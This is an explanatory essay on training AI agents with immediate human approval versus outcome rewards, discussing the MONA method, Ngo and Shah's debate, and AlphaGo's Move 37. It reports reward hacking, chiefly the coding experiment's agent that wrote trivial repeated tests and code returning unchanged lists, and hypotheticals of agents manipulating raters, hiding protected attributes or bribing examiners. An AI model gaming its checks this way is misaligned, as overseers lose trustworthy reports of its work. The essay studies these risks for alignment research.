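# What AI systems lose when they are trained only on immediate human feedback

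## What training on immediate feedback is and what it could cost

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. With immediate feedback, a person scores each action as the system takes it, before anyone knows what the action will lead to. An outcome reward instead depends on how the finished task turned out, such as whether a program passed its tests or who won a game.

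Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has argued against relying on immediate feedback, illustrates the difference with an agent (an AI system that acts over many steps) that sends an email. A person who has to rate the email immediately must guess how the recipient will take it. A person who trains on outcomes can give the email a score of zero and wait for the reply. Once the reply shows how good the email was, that person scores the later moment high or low, and the training procedure passes the credit back to the email, so nobody has to judge the email itself.

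A step is one action that a rater can score separately, such as a reply in a chat, a tool call, a line of reasoning or the sending of an email. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a step as ending when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that could affect what it does next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. The rater is the person, or sometimes the model, that scores the steps.

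Credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result, is hard. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of working out which moves led to a win in a game of Go. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as learning how an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Most of the difficulty comes from that limit on experience.

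Suppose an agent looks up an address, drafts an email, sends it and follows up two days later, and the recipient then signs a contract. One success does not show which of the four steps mattered, so the simplest training methods make all four a little more likely. Over thousands of attempts, steps that made no difference appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their adjustments cancel out, while useful steps keep becoming more likely. An immediate rating skips this process because the rater has already decided how much credit each step deserves, and she may be wrong.

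### Reward now, or reward now and later

The two kinds of training differ in what they maximize. In slightly simpler notation than Farquhar and colleagues use, the objectives are:

Ordinary objective: choose the step that maximizes r₀ + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ]

Myopic objective: choose the step that maximizes r₀

Here r₀ is the reward for the step the system takes now, and r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the remaining steps in the trajectory. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. E is an expectation, which averages over the ways the environment might respond and the later steps the system might choose, since neither is known in advance. The expected total of the discounted future rewards is the value of the situation that the current step leads to.

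The optimization horizon is the number of steps, starting with the current one, whose rewards count when training adjusts a step. Under the ordinary objective, it extends to the end of the trajectory. Myopic training has a horizon of one step, equivalent to setting γ to zero, so only a step's own rating adjusts it. Intermediate horizons count rewards for a fixed number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues expect, as a rule of thumb, that a longer horizon gives a more powerful system with more opportunity to game its rewards.

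Suppose an agent can write either a long, warm email, which one recipient in five answers, or a short, blunt one, which one in two answers. An answer earns a reward of 1, and later rewards are not discounted. Under the ordinary objective, the warm email is worth 0 now plus 0.2 later, and the blunt one is worth 0 now plus 0.5 later. After a few dozen emails of each kind, training will have begun to favor the blunt one. Under the myopic objective, both emails are worth 0 because the reward comes later, so training won't favor either one.

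So myopic training needs a different reward, one that arrives with the step and already includes a forecast of the outcome. Suppose the rater gives the warm email 0.8 and the blunt one 0.6 because warm emails look better. Training will then favor the warm email, however many recipients ignore it. If the rater knows the recipients and gives the warm email 0.2 and the blunt one 0.5, myopic training will favor the blunt email, as training on the outcome reward would have. It will probably get there sooner, because her rating doesn't depend on the luck of a single reply. Her exact numbers don't matter in this example, as long as she rates the blunt email higher.

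Approval is the part of a rating that reflects how useful the rater expects a step to be later. Farquhar's team proposes a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains one step at a time on ratings that include approval. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the method's designers, Filan (2025) pointed out that if approval exactly equals the expected future reward after a step, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. All losses from myopic training come from real raters' failure to judge that future reward exactly.

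A system produced by myopic training need not be myopic itself. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they learn from text written by people who plan. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in the blog post that accompanies the *MONA* paper, distinguish two ways a system can gain foresight. It can gain foresight through the reward, when the person who sets the rewards thinks ahead and scores promising steps highly. It can also gain foresight through optimization, when training adds up later rewards and discovers which early steps lead to them. They attribute most of the usual power of reinforcement learning to optimization. Myopic training gives up this second source of foresight entirely and relies on the reward.

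### What the rater has seen, and how far a reward travels

The email example combines two choices that a developer can make separately. The first is whether the rater sees only the step she is scoring or also what followed it. The second is whether training applies a reward only to the step it was given for or also to the steps before it.

| | A rating adjusts only its own step | Training carries rewards back to earlier steps |
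| --- | --- | --- |
| The rater has seen only the step | Single-reply preference tuning; MONA | Step ratings that training adds up over the trajectory |
| The rater has also seen what followed | Rating each step after the whole trajectory | Ordinary outcome reinforcement learning |

Single-reply preference tuning, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most familiar of these. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the chat model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. A preference-trained assistant is a chat model tuned mainly in this way. The rater sees the reply but not what the user did with it afterwards, and training typically ignores anything that happens after the reply. Lindner told Filan that this "is kind of MONA already". For him, the open question is what happens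 when developers train agents the same way. He imagines a developer who lets an agent work for about an hour and then asks whether its approach to the problem is good, instead of letting it work for a day and checking the final result.

His example also shows that what counts as "immediate" depends on the size of the step. An hour of an agent's work may contain hundreds of clicks and commands, and if they all count as one step, training can still discover clever combinations of them. Lindner advises picking the largest step in which the developer does not expect the model to do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. All else equal, myopic training should lose less capability when steps are larger, but the rater then has more to take in before she can judge each one.

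Ordinary outcome reinforcement learning is in the opposite corner of the table. A test suite or a referee scores the result, and training distributes the credit among the steps that led to it. An outcome-trained agent is a model trained this way on the checked results of whole tasks. Rating each step after the whole trajectory mixes the two approaches. The rater sees how things went before she scores a step, such as an email, but her score adjusts only that step.

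The remaining cell, step ratings that training adds up, causes the most confusion, largely because of the word "process". Lindner told Filan that some people once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does. Applied to reasoning models today, the term typically means that each step earns a reward while training still optimizes the sum. A reader of the blog post asked whether MONA simply meant using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. A co-author replied that it also meant not propagating rewards backwards in time, which he called a "semi-orthogonal axis". In the paper's main experiments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received identical feedback, so only the horizon differed. A finding that step ratings help or hurt can therefore be evidence about short horizons only if training did not add the ratings up.

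Neither axis is really a pair of boxes. I have mentioned the intermediate horizons; the rater's information comes in degrees as well.

For an agent that uses a computer, the same author recommends showing the rater the screen right after a click, because this seems safe and prevents a lot of silly errors. A developer can gradually go further, giving the rater predictions, then forecasts by expert teams, then simulations. At the extreme, the rater plays out the whole trajectory in the real world and uses the final reward to work out what each step deserved. Farquhar and colleagues note that this is ordinary reinforcement learning, with none of the benefits they want. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces one of their experiments, treats the range between these extremes as an open problem and begins to map it. The methods in the table's left-hand column therefore differ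 a great deal in practice, and rating after the fact is closer to outcome training than its position in the table suggests.

### What counts as a cost

One reason to accept a loss of capability is that myopic training removes the incentive for a kind of reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not want). When later rewards also reinforce earlier steps, a system can gain from a step whose only use is to inflate a later score, such as writing weak tests for the code it is about to produce. This can be very hard for a rater to spot. Under myopic training, later rewards don't affect how the current step is adjusted, so the system gains nothing from setting them up. It can still gain by making the current step look better than it is.

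Capability cost is the loss in true task quality compared with training on outcomes. Measured reward is the wrong way to judge it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition", since only ordinary training maximizes that reward. In their coding experiment, the MONA agent scored lower on tests it had written itself but higher on good tests the researchers had held back. Measured reward alone would have shown a loss where true quality improved. The team built the environment to make gaming easy, so the result shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions but is weak evidence of how often they do.

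Quality also depends on what a developer can afford, and immediate feedback is expensive because every step needs a rating. A test suite can score a thousand finished programs for almost nothing, but rating each step of a thousand fifty-step programs takes fifty thousand ratings. Leike and colleagues thought in 2018 that rating every interaction was usually impractical because reinforcement learning needs so much experience. Their example is an agent that takes weeks of real time to learn an Atari game. Models can replace human raters, but running them also costs money. One reader of the MONA blog post sketched a training run in which a computer-using agent takes a trillion small actions, totaling ten trillion tokens, and three models use ten thousand tokens to debate each action. The judging would take a thousand times as many tokens as the acting. The author who replied thought the debate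 unnecessary for a system that weak, and suggested steps of perhaps a hundred such actions. Longer steps would reduce the ratio to ten to one if the debates stayed the same length.

On the other hand, immediate feedback may reduce the number of attempts a system needs, because rating each step as it happens removes the need to work out which steps led to a good or bad outcome. Lindner told Filan that his team saw something similar in some experiments. With MONA, the agent found good first steps more easily, training reinforced them, and the agent then explored more from there. He also thought that collecting approval would be expensive, and he did not claim to know whether the gains would outweigh the expense. I don't expect the answer to be the same in every case.

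 It presumably depends on how long the trajectories are and how cheaply someone can check the result.

The last drawback is a ceiling on what the system can learn, which more money does not remove. Leike and colleagues observe that people who provide demonstrations, or directly judge how valuable an action is, have to know roughly how to do the task well, and that systems trained on such guidance typically do not become strongly superhuman. Farquhar and colleagues are more hopeful, and claim that MONA can exceed human performance. But they grant that it would have had trouble producing Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol that at first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Raters who mistake a brilliant move for a blunder will train the system not to play it, and adding more raters of the same strength will not help.

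Lindner describes a range from pure imitation of a person to full optimization of outcomes, with approval somewhere between. People can often recognize a better move than they could have found, so training on approval should produce more capable systems than imitation does. But a system trained this way can't learn strategies whose merit the rater fails to see even when shown them, unless it happens on them for some other reason.

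### Where the views part

One view, close to Ngo's, is that these drawbacks are too severe for ambitious agents, which must instead learn from outcomes. Rewarding outcomes only requires people to recognize a good result, whereas giving immediate feedback requires them to anticipate how each step will contribute to one, and so to understand in advance most of what they want the agent to discover.

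Farquhar and his co-authors argue instead that a rater's foresight can replace outcomes well enough to yield very useful systems. Lindner told Filan that MONA probably could not match outcome training when the reward is well specified or the developer is lucky, but he thought it could get significantly past human level and, for instance, automate AI safety research. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because it considered their failures limited enough to catch by other means.

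Others would keep the one-step adjustment but require less foresight from the rater, who would score the email after a reply arrives or after a simulation produces a plausible one. This removes much of the guesswork. But the rating then depends again on the consequences of the agent's actions, which brings back some of the incentive to manipulate those consequences. Farquhar's team resists the approach for this reason.

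Much of this disagreement is about facts. One is how much harm an error in the rater's judgment does. A bad rating might send the agent on a brief detour, or it might teach a habit that spoils every later attempt. Another is how well people judge unfinished work, since their foresight can replace outcomes only if it is good enough. This surely varies with the task. An arithmetic slip is visible on the line where it occurs, but the quality of a business plan or a research direction may take years to show. Training on outcomes is also difficult for such tasks, because nobody can wait years for each reward.

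If preference tuning already resembles MONA, the gains developers got by adding outcome rewards to preference-trained assistants give some indication of how much the shorter horizon had been limiting them. One reader of the blog post asked why companies had not already adopted MONA-style training for computer-using agents if it worked for capabilities. The author who replied declined to speculate about his employer, but he denied that any laboratory is so competent that its omissions settle the question. That seems right, and what companies have left untried is weak evidence. But they did try outcome rewards, and the resulting models are available for comparison.

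## The case that agents must learn from outcomes

The argument for outcome rewards depends on who does the credit assignment, which outcome training leaves to the agent and myopic training gives to the rater. Ngo, who made this argument at length in 2020, thinks a rater can do credit assignment only if she is more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a significant margin.

Ngo's main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. A few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go. Ngo thinks the project would have taken years or decades longer if the developers had first had to understand the advantages of each of AlphaGo's moves. Similarly, if an agent is building a rocket in simulation, a rater who waits can see whether the rocket flies, but a rater who judges each step as it happens must know which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later, or she has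 no reason to approve when the agent makes them.

### Turning approval into reward, and back

Some algebra makes the comparison more exact. Write M(s, a) for the approval that a rater gives to step a in situation s. Ngo points out that for any M there is a reward function under which ordinary reinforcement learning favors the same steps:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the situation that the step leads to, and the maximum is over the steps a′ available there. The reward for a step is the rater's approval of it, minus the discounted approval she would give to the best next step. For example, the rater overrated the warm email at 0.8. Two days later the recipient has not answered, and the rater gives the best follow-up only 0.2. Without discounting, the reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the email and 0.2 for the follow-up, which is the last step. The two rewards add up to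 0.8, her original rating of the email.

So anyone who can supply approval can supply an equivalent reward, but the conversion alone gains nothing. Ngo grants that myopic training would even learn faster in this case, since it skips credit assignment. The rater's mistake also remains. Outcome training does better only if she notices the mistake and lets later rewards correct it. Once she knows that the warm email failed, she can drop the 0.8 and give the exchange a low score. Ordinary reinforcement learning carries that correction back to the email, which myopic training on immediate feedback cannot do.

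Converting a reward into approval is much harder. The rater needs to know the value of every step, assuming good play afterwards. In Go, the reward is a one-line rule, but the matching approval function is a complete solution to the game, which nobody has. This example overstates the difficulty a little, because myopic training needs only a rater who can usually tell which of the options the agent tries is better. A rater can probably do that for routine work, but Ngo has in mind agents that find novel strategies, whose steps nobody yet knows how to value.

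One argument for learning from outcomes is that a rater who managed to train an agent on immediate feedback would probably do it by predicting what each step will lead to and judging how good that result would be. The rater could skip the prediction by waiting to see the result. It is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft, and a startup idea after somebody has tried it. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, replied that a rater with AI help could be more capable than the agent, and that people often judge actions without forecasting their consequences.

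### Whether results are easier to judge than steps

Ngo believes that people naturally think in terms of outcomes and are bad at handing out rewards step by step. Leike and colleagues base their proposal on a related assumption, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods for finding such a trip can take exponential time.

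The same problem shows how hard it can be to judge a step. Anyone who could always tell whether a partial route can be extended to a valid one could build a whole route by adding one point at a time. Judging partial routes perfectly is therefore about as hard as solving the problem, even though judging finished routes is trivial.

Evidence about how people actually give rewards is less favorable to Ngo. Leike and colleagues report that people generally do poorly when they train agents by giving numerical rewards directly. They often reward progress toward the goal, and their rewards depend on how the agent currently behaves. This suggests that judging steps comes more naturally to people than Ngo allows, though it may not produce the best agent. Ngo accepts that developers may need some rewards for progress at first, such as a point for killing a powerful monster in a computer game. He expects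 developers to remove these rewards once the agent has got going, so that the rewards do not shape its long-term incentives.

Leike and colleagues also discuss two existing families of myopic algorithms. In TAMER, a person's feedback expresses how valuable an action is. In COACH, it expresses how much better or worse the action is than what the agent would usually do. An advantage of both over imitation is that a person who can't do a backflip could still teach an agent to do one. But both make the person solve the credit assignment problem, which limits the agent's "potential for ingenuity". The person must also guard against bad long-term consequences, since the agent has no reason to look out for them. Leike and colleagues accept that myopic training may be enough where people can assign credit fairly easily. A backflip is presumably such a task, because an onlooker can see whether the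 body is starting to rotate.

Ngo also doubts that the rater's extra work makes the agent much safer. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph well, the rater has to predict the rest of the book. If her prediction is detailed enough to tell whether the book will sell, it may reproduce the propaganda and sway her. If it is too vague to sway her, Ngo argues, it is also too vague for her to reward plans that depend on such detail. Any safety from immediate feedback would then come from the same vagueness that makes the agent less competent. He allows that manipulation might need finer detail than useful work does, but he thinks the reverse is more likely, since engineering plans are generally more fragile than persuasion.

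### A ceiling on discovery

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human judgement can limit what an agent discovers. David Silver was the first author of the paper that introduced AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They call it "prejudgement" when an expert judges an agent's action without seeing its consequences. They write that relying on this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates.

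Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from the environment, which they call grounded. They object to rewards based on a person's judgment of an action before its consequences are known. A health assistant could instead earn its reward from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent that designs materials from the tensile strength measured in a simulator. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences they have experienced. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty is measuring a consequence of the recipe, while an expert who reads the recipe and approves it is prejudging.

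They argue in part that a step may bring no immediate benefit, or even do harm in the short term, and still contribute to long-term success. They also argue that an agent trained on human reasoning and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and looking at the results. A rater who accepted the physics of her time would presumably have given low ratings to the first steps toward the physics that replaced it.

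The essay's evidence comes mainly from systems that learned from checked results. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs, started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each proof, and became the first program to win a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results do not show how well the systems would have done on the same tasks if trained on immediate ratings. Nobody trained a version of AlphaProof on mathematicians' opinions of each line, and the essay, which is a statement of position, makes no such comparison.

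Silver and Sutton also give a weaker and a stronger version of the ceiling. In the passage on prejudgement, they say agents cannot learn steps that the rater fails to appreciate. Later, they write that agents trained in the human-centered way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The later claim is too strong, because people can often recognize better work than they could produce, as Lindner said of approval. How much better depends on the task, so a good test case is one in which the best available raters failed to recognize a good step when they saw it.

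### Move 37

The usual example is Move 37, the AlphaGo move that top players at first mistook for a blunder. Leike and colleagues write that no human would have recommended it and that it completely turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous it was.

Suppose DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on the approval of top professionals, and the program had tried this move during training. The rater sees the board just after the move but not the rest of the game. She gives the move 0.3 and the conventional move she would have played herself 0.5, so training makes the program play the strange move less often. Eventually the program stops trying it, and further training on her ratings never brings it back.

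Suppose that training rewards only wins, and that in positions like this one the strange move wins 55 games in 100 and the conventional move wins 50. A single game is almost no evidence of which is better. Over thousands of games the difference adds up, and training makes the strange move more likely, even if nobody understands why it works or notices it.

*A ceiling for human expertise*, a blog post about AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, describes a disagreement that goes beyond one famous move. AlphaGo Zero played far better than any person, but DeepMind found that the move its network rated most likely matched the one a human professional had played in at most about 50 percent of positions. The rate of disagreement overstates how often a human rater would misjudge the program's moves, since many positions offer several moves of similar quality, and a professional might approve of a move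 that she would not have chosen. Still, it makes it less likely that strong players would have misjudged only a handful of the program's moves.

Move 37 is also an imperfect comparison of immediate ratings with outcome rewards. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself, and it searched many moves ahead during play. The search partly explains the move, but it relied in part on estimates of who would win, which AlphaGo had learned from finished games. Without outcomes, those estimates would have had to come from people.

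Go also suits outcome training unusually well, because everyone agrees on what counts as a win and a program can check it. *The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper on how researchers design rewards, notes that the 2016 AlphaGo paper discusses its reward function in two brief sentences. Farquhar and colleagues point out that move 37 was good because Go's reward is perfectly specified. If the reward had been flawed, a baffling move with a high score might have meant that the agent had found a good strategy people had missed, or that it had reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward was wrong. They do not think people can, in general, tell which has happened, or even notice that the question has come up.

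*MONA* acknowledges this drawback. Farquhar and colleagues take AlphaGo as proof that ordinary reinforcement learning goes beyond the strategies human experts can understand. Their method deliberately keeps the agent within those strategies, and they accept that it will miss some very good strategies that humans can't understand, along with harmful ones. In their view, whether missing the good ones outweighs avoiding the harmful ones depends on how much good or harm novel strategies can do and how likely training is to find each kind. The two sides therefore agree about Go but disagree about how much of the work people want from AI resembles it.

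### What outcome training needs

Outcome training can beat immediate feedback only if the developer can trust the measure of the outcome. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment on Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, a network that learns to score behavior from human feedback, then froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The model's scores for the agent kept rising while the agent's true game score plummeted. An agent that learns from a flawed measure will discover strategies its designers never thought of, but those strategies may be ways to exploit the flaw.

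Silver and Sutton suggest letting the reward adapt. If a user asked for help learning Spanish, the system might choose exam results as the reward, then gradually correct that choice using the user's reported satisfaction. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee good behavior. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, questions whether the sketch amounts to a plan. A capable enough agent could raise a student's Spanish score by bribing the examiner, or raise reported satisfaction by pressuring the student, whereas AlphaGo had no comparable way to win at Go without playing well.

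Outcomes also have to be known soon enough to use in training. Ngo expects almost all outcome training to happen in simulation, where agents can easily try things. Once an agent is competent enough to deploy, he says, a developer can reward it for consequences that appear a week or a month later. Many appear within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and has to backtrack. For plans that run over years or decades, he concedes that raters will have to predict the outcome whichever method they use. Silver and Sutton likewise note that a new drug needs real-world trials, which nobody can complete overnight. Ngo also exempts agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories, from much of his criticism. He would welcome some immediate feedback in a process that mostly learns from outcomes.

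Finally, the agent needs enough attempts to tell good steps from lucky ones. AlphaProof had a hundred million proofs to learn from, and most work outside games, mathematics and software offers far fewer. Ngo says he would rate myopic training's chances higher if assigning credit over long tasks turned out to be a major bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

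## The case that a rater's foresight can replace outcomes

Rohin Shah agreed with much of what Ngo wrote in 2020. He granted that asking people for approval would be a serious handicap if they could specify rewards correctly instead, but he doubted that they can. He also pointed out that waiting for outcomes does not remove the need for prediction, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. Either the agent or a person has to predict the action's long-run effects. Shah preferred the person, perhaps with the agent's help, because he knew of no good way to ensure that an agent relying on its own predictions would choose steps that people consider good.

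A rater who predicts where an action will lead has also done the credit assignment. Ngo had shown how to convert the rater's approval into a reward, but Shah saw no point in doing so because the agent would then have to repeat that work. The agent's task would also be harder, because methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of a step partly from the current estimates for later steps, which keep changing as the agent learns. Shah treats approval as a fixed target, which an agent can learn much as an image classifier learns its labels.

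Shah also thought that people make less dangerous mistakes when they approve actions than when they write reward functions. Designers once gave a boat-racing agent points for hitting targets, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets without ever finishing the lap. A person rating each move would not have approved of this. Shah conceded that a person handing out the rewards by hand would probably have avoided the problem too, but he thought people are better at saying whether an action was good than at choosing numbers for an agent to add up.

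### How capable the rater has to be

Ngo challenged Shah to say how anyone could train an agent to superhuman skill at something like Go without assigning values to outcomes. Shah proposed making the rater superhuman too, and named two ways to do it, iterated amplification and debate. In iterated amplification, a person works through hard questions with the help of AI systems, which then learn from the combined result. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The judge and one debater can together rate the other debater, and they should be more capable than the judge alone.

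Such a rater is too slow to do the work itself, so a developer would use its ratings to train a fast agent. That agent could outperform any human while remaining less capable than its rater. It could find strategies that nobody had thought of, as long as the rater would have found them with enough time.

Shah's case depends on this condition. A developer who wants an agent to become more capable than its rater is counting on the agent to generalize beyond its ratings. Shah did not expect myopic training to produce much better generalization than ordinary reinforcement learning. He agreed that a rater training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on how good the consequences are. For such agents, he therefore concedes much of Ngo's argument.

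Ngo had also assumed a more capable rater, and he still thought she would do best by looking at results. He expected a debate about which step to take to go much better if the judge could refer to what happened afterwards. Shah replied that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubts that they get there by comparing outcomes. That may be true of moral judgments, but an engineer's habits are useful largely because past results have corrected them, and an agent looking for novel strategies will often produce steps that no habit covers.

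Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, later relied on a weaker assumption, that evaluating a plan is easier than producing and executing one. They designed their method for AI systems whose plans people can no longer reliably anticipate. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks someone should definitely do it, although he would not have come up with it himself. He concludes that an agent trained on his ratings could become much better at research than he is, and that better researchers could train an even better agent.

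### How MONA trains an agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. These agents take the actions that their overseer would approve of most, instead of pursuing a goal of their own. Farquhar and colleagues credit him with a conceptual target similar to theirs, which they turned into a training method and tested. The MONA objective is:

Choose the step that maximizes rᴵ + rᴬ

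Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, which the step earns by itself, and rᴬ is the approval. The instantaneous reward is often zero until the end of a task. When the agent sends its email, there is no result yet, so rᴵ is 0, and the rater might set rᴬ at 0.5. When the recipient signs the contract, the last step earns an rᴵ of 1. Training uses that 1 to adjust only the last step, not the step that sent the email.

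The agent works through the whole task as usual. The developer then splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard training update as if every step were a complete task. This requires only a small change to existing training software, but obtaining the approval is expensive.

Approval can come from many sources. A person can score or compare steps, a model can learn to predict her scores, an AI system can check each step against written principles, or a programmer can write a formula. The agent may explain its step before the rater decides, though this gives it another chance to make a bad step sound good. Farquhar's team also suggests prediction markets and entire research projects as sources of approval. These could take weeks, which is acceptable because training does not have to happen while the agent is working. Immediate feedback can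 therefore be slow, provided that the rater does not find out what the step led to.

The main restriction is that approval should not depend on observing the consequences of the agent's action. This rules out several popular ways of generating step ratings automatically. Reward hacking came back when the team computed approval by playing out the rest of the task.

### Whose foresight the approval expresses

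Farquhar and colleagues describe several kinds of approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. In the most cautious version, the rater imagines finishing the task herself and approves a step if it would help her do so. The agent then learns only steps she could have used, which limits it severely. For example, a Go player rating this way would mark down a strong opening move if she did not know how to follow it up.

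A less restrictive rater predicts how useful the step will be if the agent itself continues the task, without watching what it does next. She can approve a step that she couldn't follow up herself, as long as she sees why it helps. Farquhar's team expects this kind of approval to be the right choice in many cases, and says its main experiments use it.

Alternatively, the rater can leave the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market. The agent can then learn any strategy that this predictor understands, but the rater has to trust the predictor's motives. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that summarizes loan applications and is supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. If the agent hinted at the nationality in a way that would raise its later score, traders in a prediction market might spot the hint and bet on a high score. The rater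 would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

Filan argued that the problem depends on how much the rater knows. She has no reason to approve the hint if she doesn't foresee the high score, and she will disapprove if she foresees it and understands how it comes about. The danger arises when she knows that a step will lead to a high score but not how. Lindner thought this unlikely when one person thinks ahead, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

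Go gives some idea of what a stronger predictor could recover. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks AlphaGo's Move 37 baffled the best players less than people usually say. Lee Sedol was away from the board at the time, but he thought hard about the move when he returned and did not treat it as a mistake. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand the idea behind it. Filan guesses that a strong amateur would have rated the move low, but that a top player of the time might have rated it highly.

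He thinks some of the opening moves that AI programs introduced are harder cases, because their purpose may become clear only about ten moves later. Ten moves are a small part of a game that typically lasts about two hundred, so a rater who could look that far ahead might recognize the value of many of these openings. This is one enthusiast's reading, and Filan himself proposed getting better evidence by training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Lindner liked the idea and guessed that good enough raters could take a myopically trained program well past human level.

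### The coding experiment

In the best-known test of MONA on a language model, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. MONA scored better on held-out tests, but how much we can infer about capability from that score depends on the details of the experiment. Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, and 1,149 simple Python problems, of which they kept 500 for evaluation. Each attempt has only two steps. The agent first reads a problem and writes ten tests. It then writes code, and its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character.

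A separate copy of the model, which does not learn, rates the tests. It is instructed to check whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together cover the problem. This simulates a rater who can judge part of the work and must rely on the agent for the rest. The test rating counts a tenth as much as the code reward. Both methods receive the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning lets the code reward influence how the agent writes tests.

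Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training updates, but their tests had already begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent's tests used only single words and an empty text as inputs. The MONA agent's tests also included whole sentences, single letters and a text of one space.

After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was openly gaming its rewards. Asked to write a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code returned the list unchanged. The tests were valid and correct, so the agent lost no reward for them in the first step, and the code passed them all. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. That made its code only eight characters longer and added 0.016 to the length penalty, but the ordinary agent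 had no reason to accept even that increase. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

These habits explain why the ordinary agent did worse on the researchers' own tests across ten training runs. It is less clear why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too. A trivial test can be valid and correct, so a rater that checked only for validity and correctness would have rated it as highly as a thorough one.

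When Filan pressed him on this point, Lindner said the main reason was probably that the model rating the tests scored fuller ones slightly higher despite its instructions. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner expected that the agent would still have avoided trivial tests, because it was not inclined to write them at the start and nothing in myopic training would have pushed it toward them. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are also the shortest and easiest to write. Lindner defended the imperfect rater as realistic, since a person with only a rough sense of good testing would also find ten identical tests strange. If the rater's preference for fuller tests was the main reason, MONA worked partly because the rater had some foresight about coverage that the designers had not intended.

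The team's prompt also complicates the result, because it told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Google had already trained the model heavily on similar problems, so without this handicap, further training on them would not have improved it. When the team removed the handicap, the ordinary agent still learned to game its rewards and the MONA agent still did not, but the MONA agent also learned nothing new. Much of its improvement in the main experiment was therefore probably the recovery of a skill that the prompt had suppressed. This is decent evidence that approval can bring out skills a model already has, but little evidence on whether it can teach new ones, which is where Ngo expects the drawback to be.

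Two-step tasks also leave very little credit to assign, so the experiment can't show how well a rater's foresight works over fifty steps. Farquhar's team compared MONA only with ordinary training on a flawed measure. They didn't train an agent directly on their good tests, as a developer who had those tests could have done, so the experiment can't show how much capability MONA loses when the outcome measure is reliable.

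### Ratings that already contain a forecast

Research on how people rate agents when nobody asks them for forecasts provides some evidence for one-step training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50, for a mild electric shock, and 50, for praise and treats. The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. In the first two rounds, one group of workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an alright dog that avoided them by a long detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every group saw the detour.

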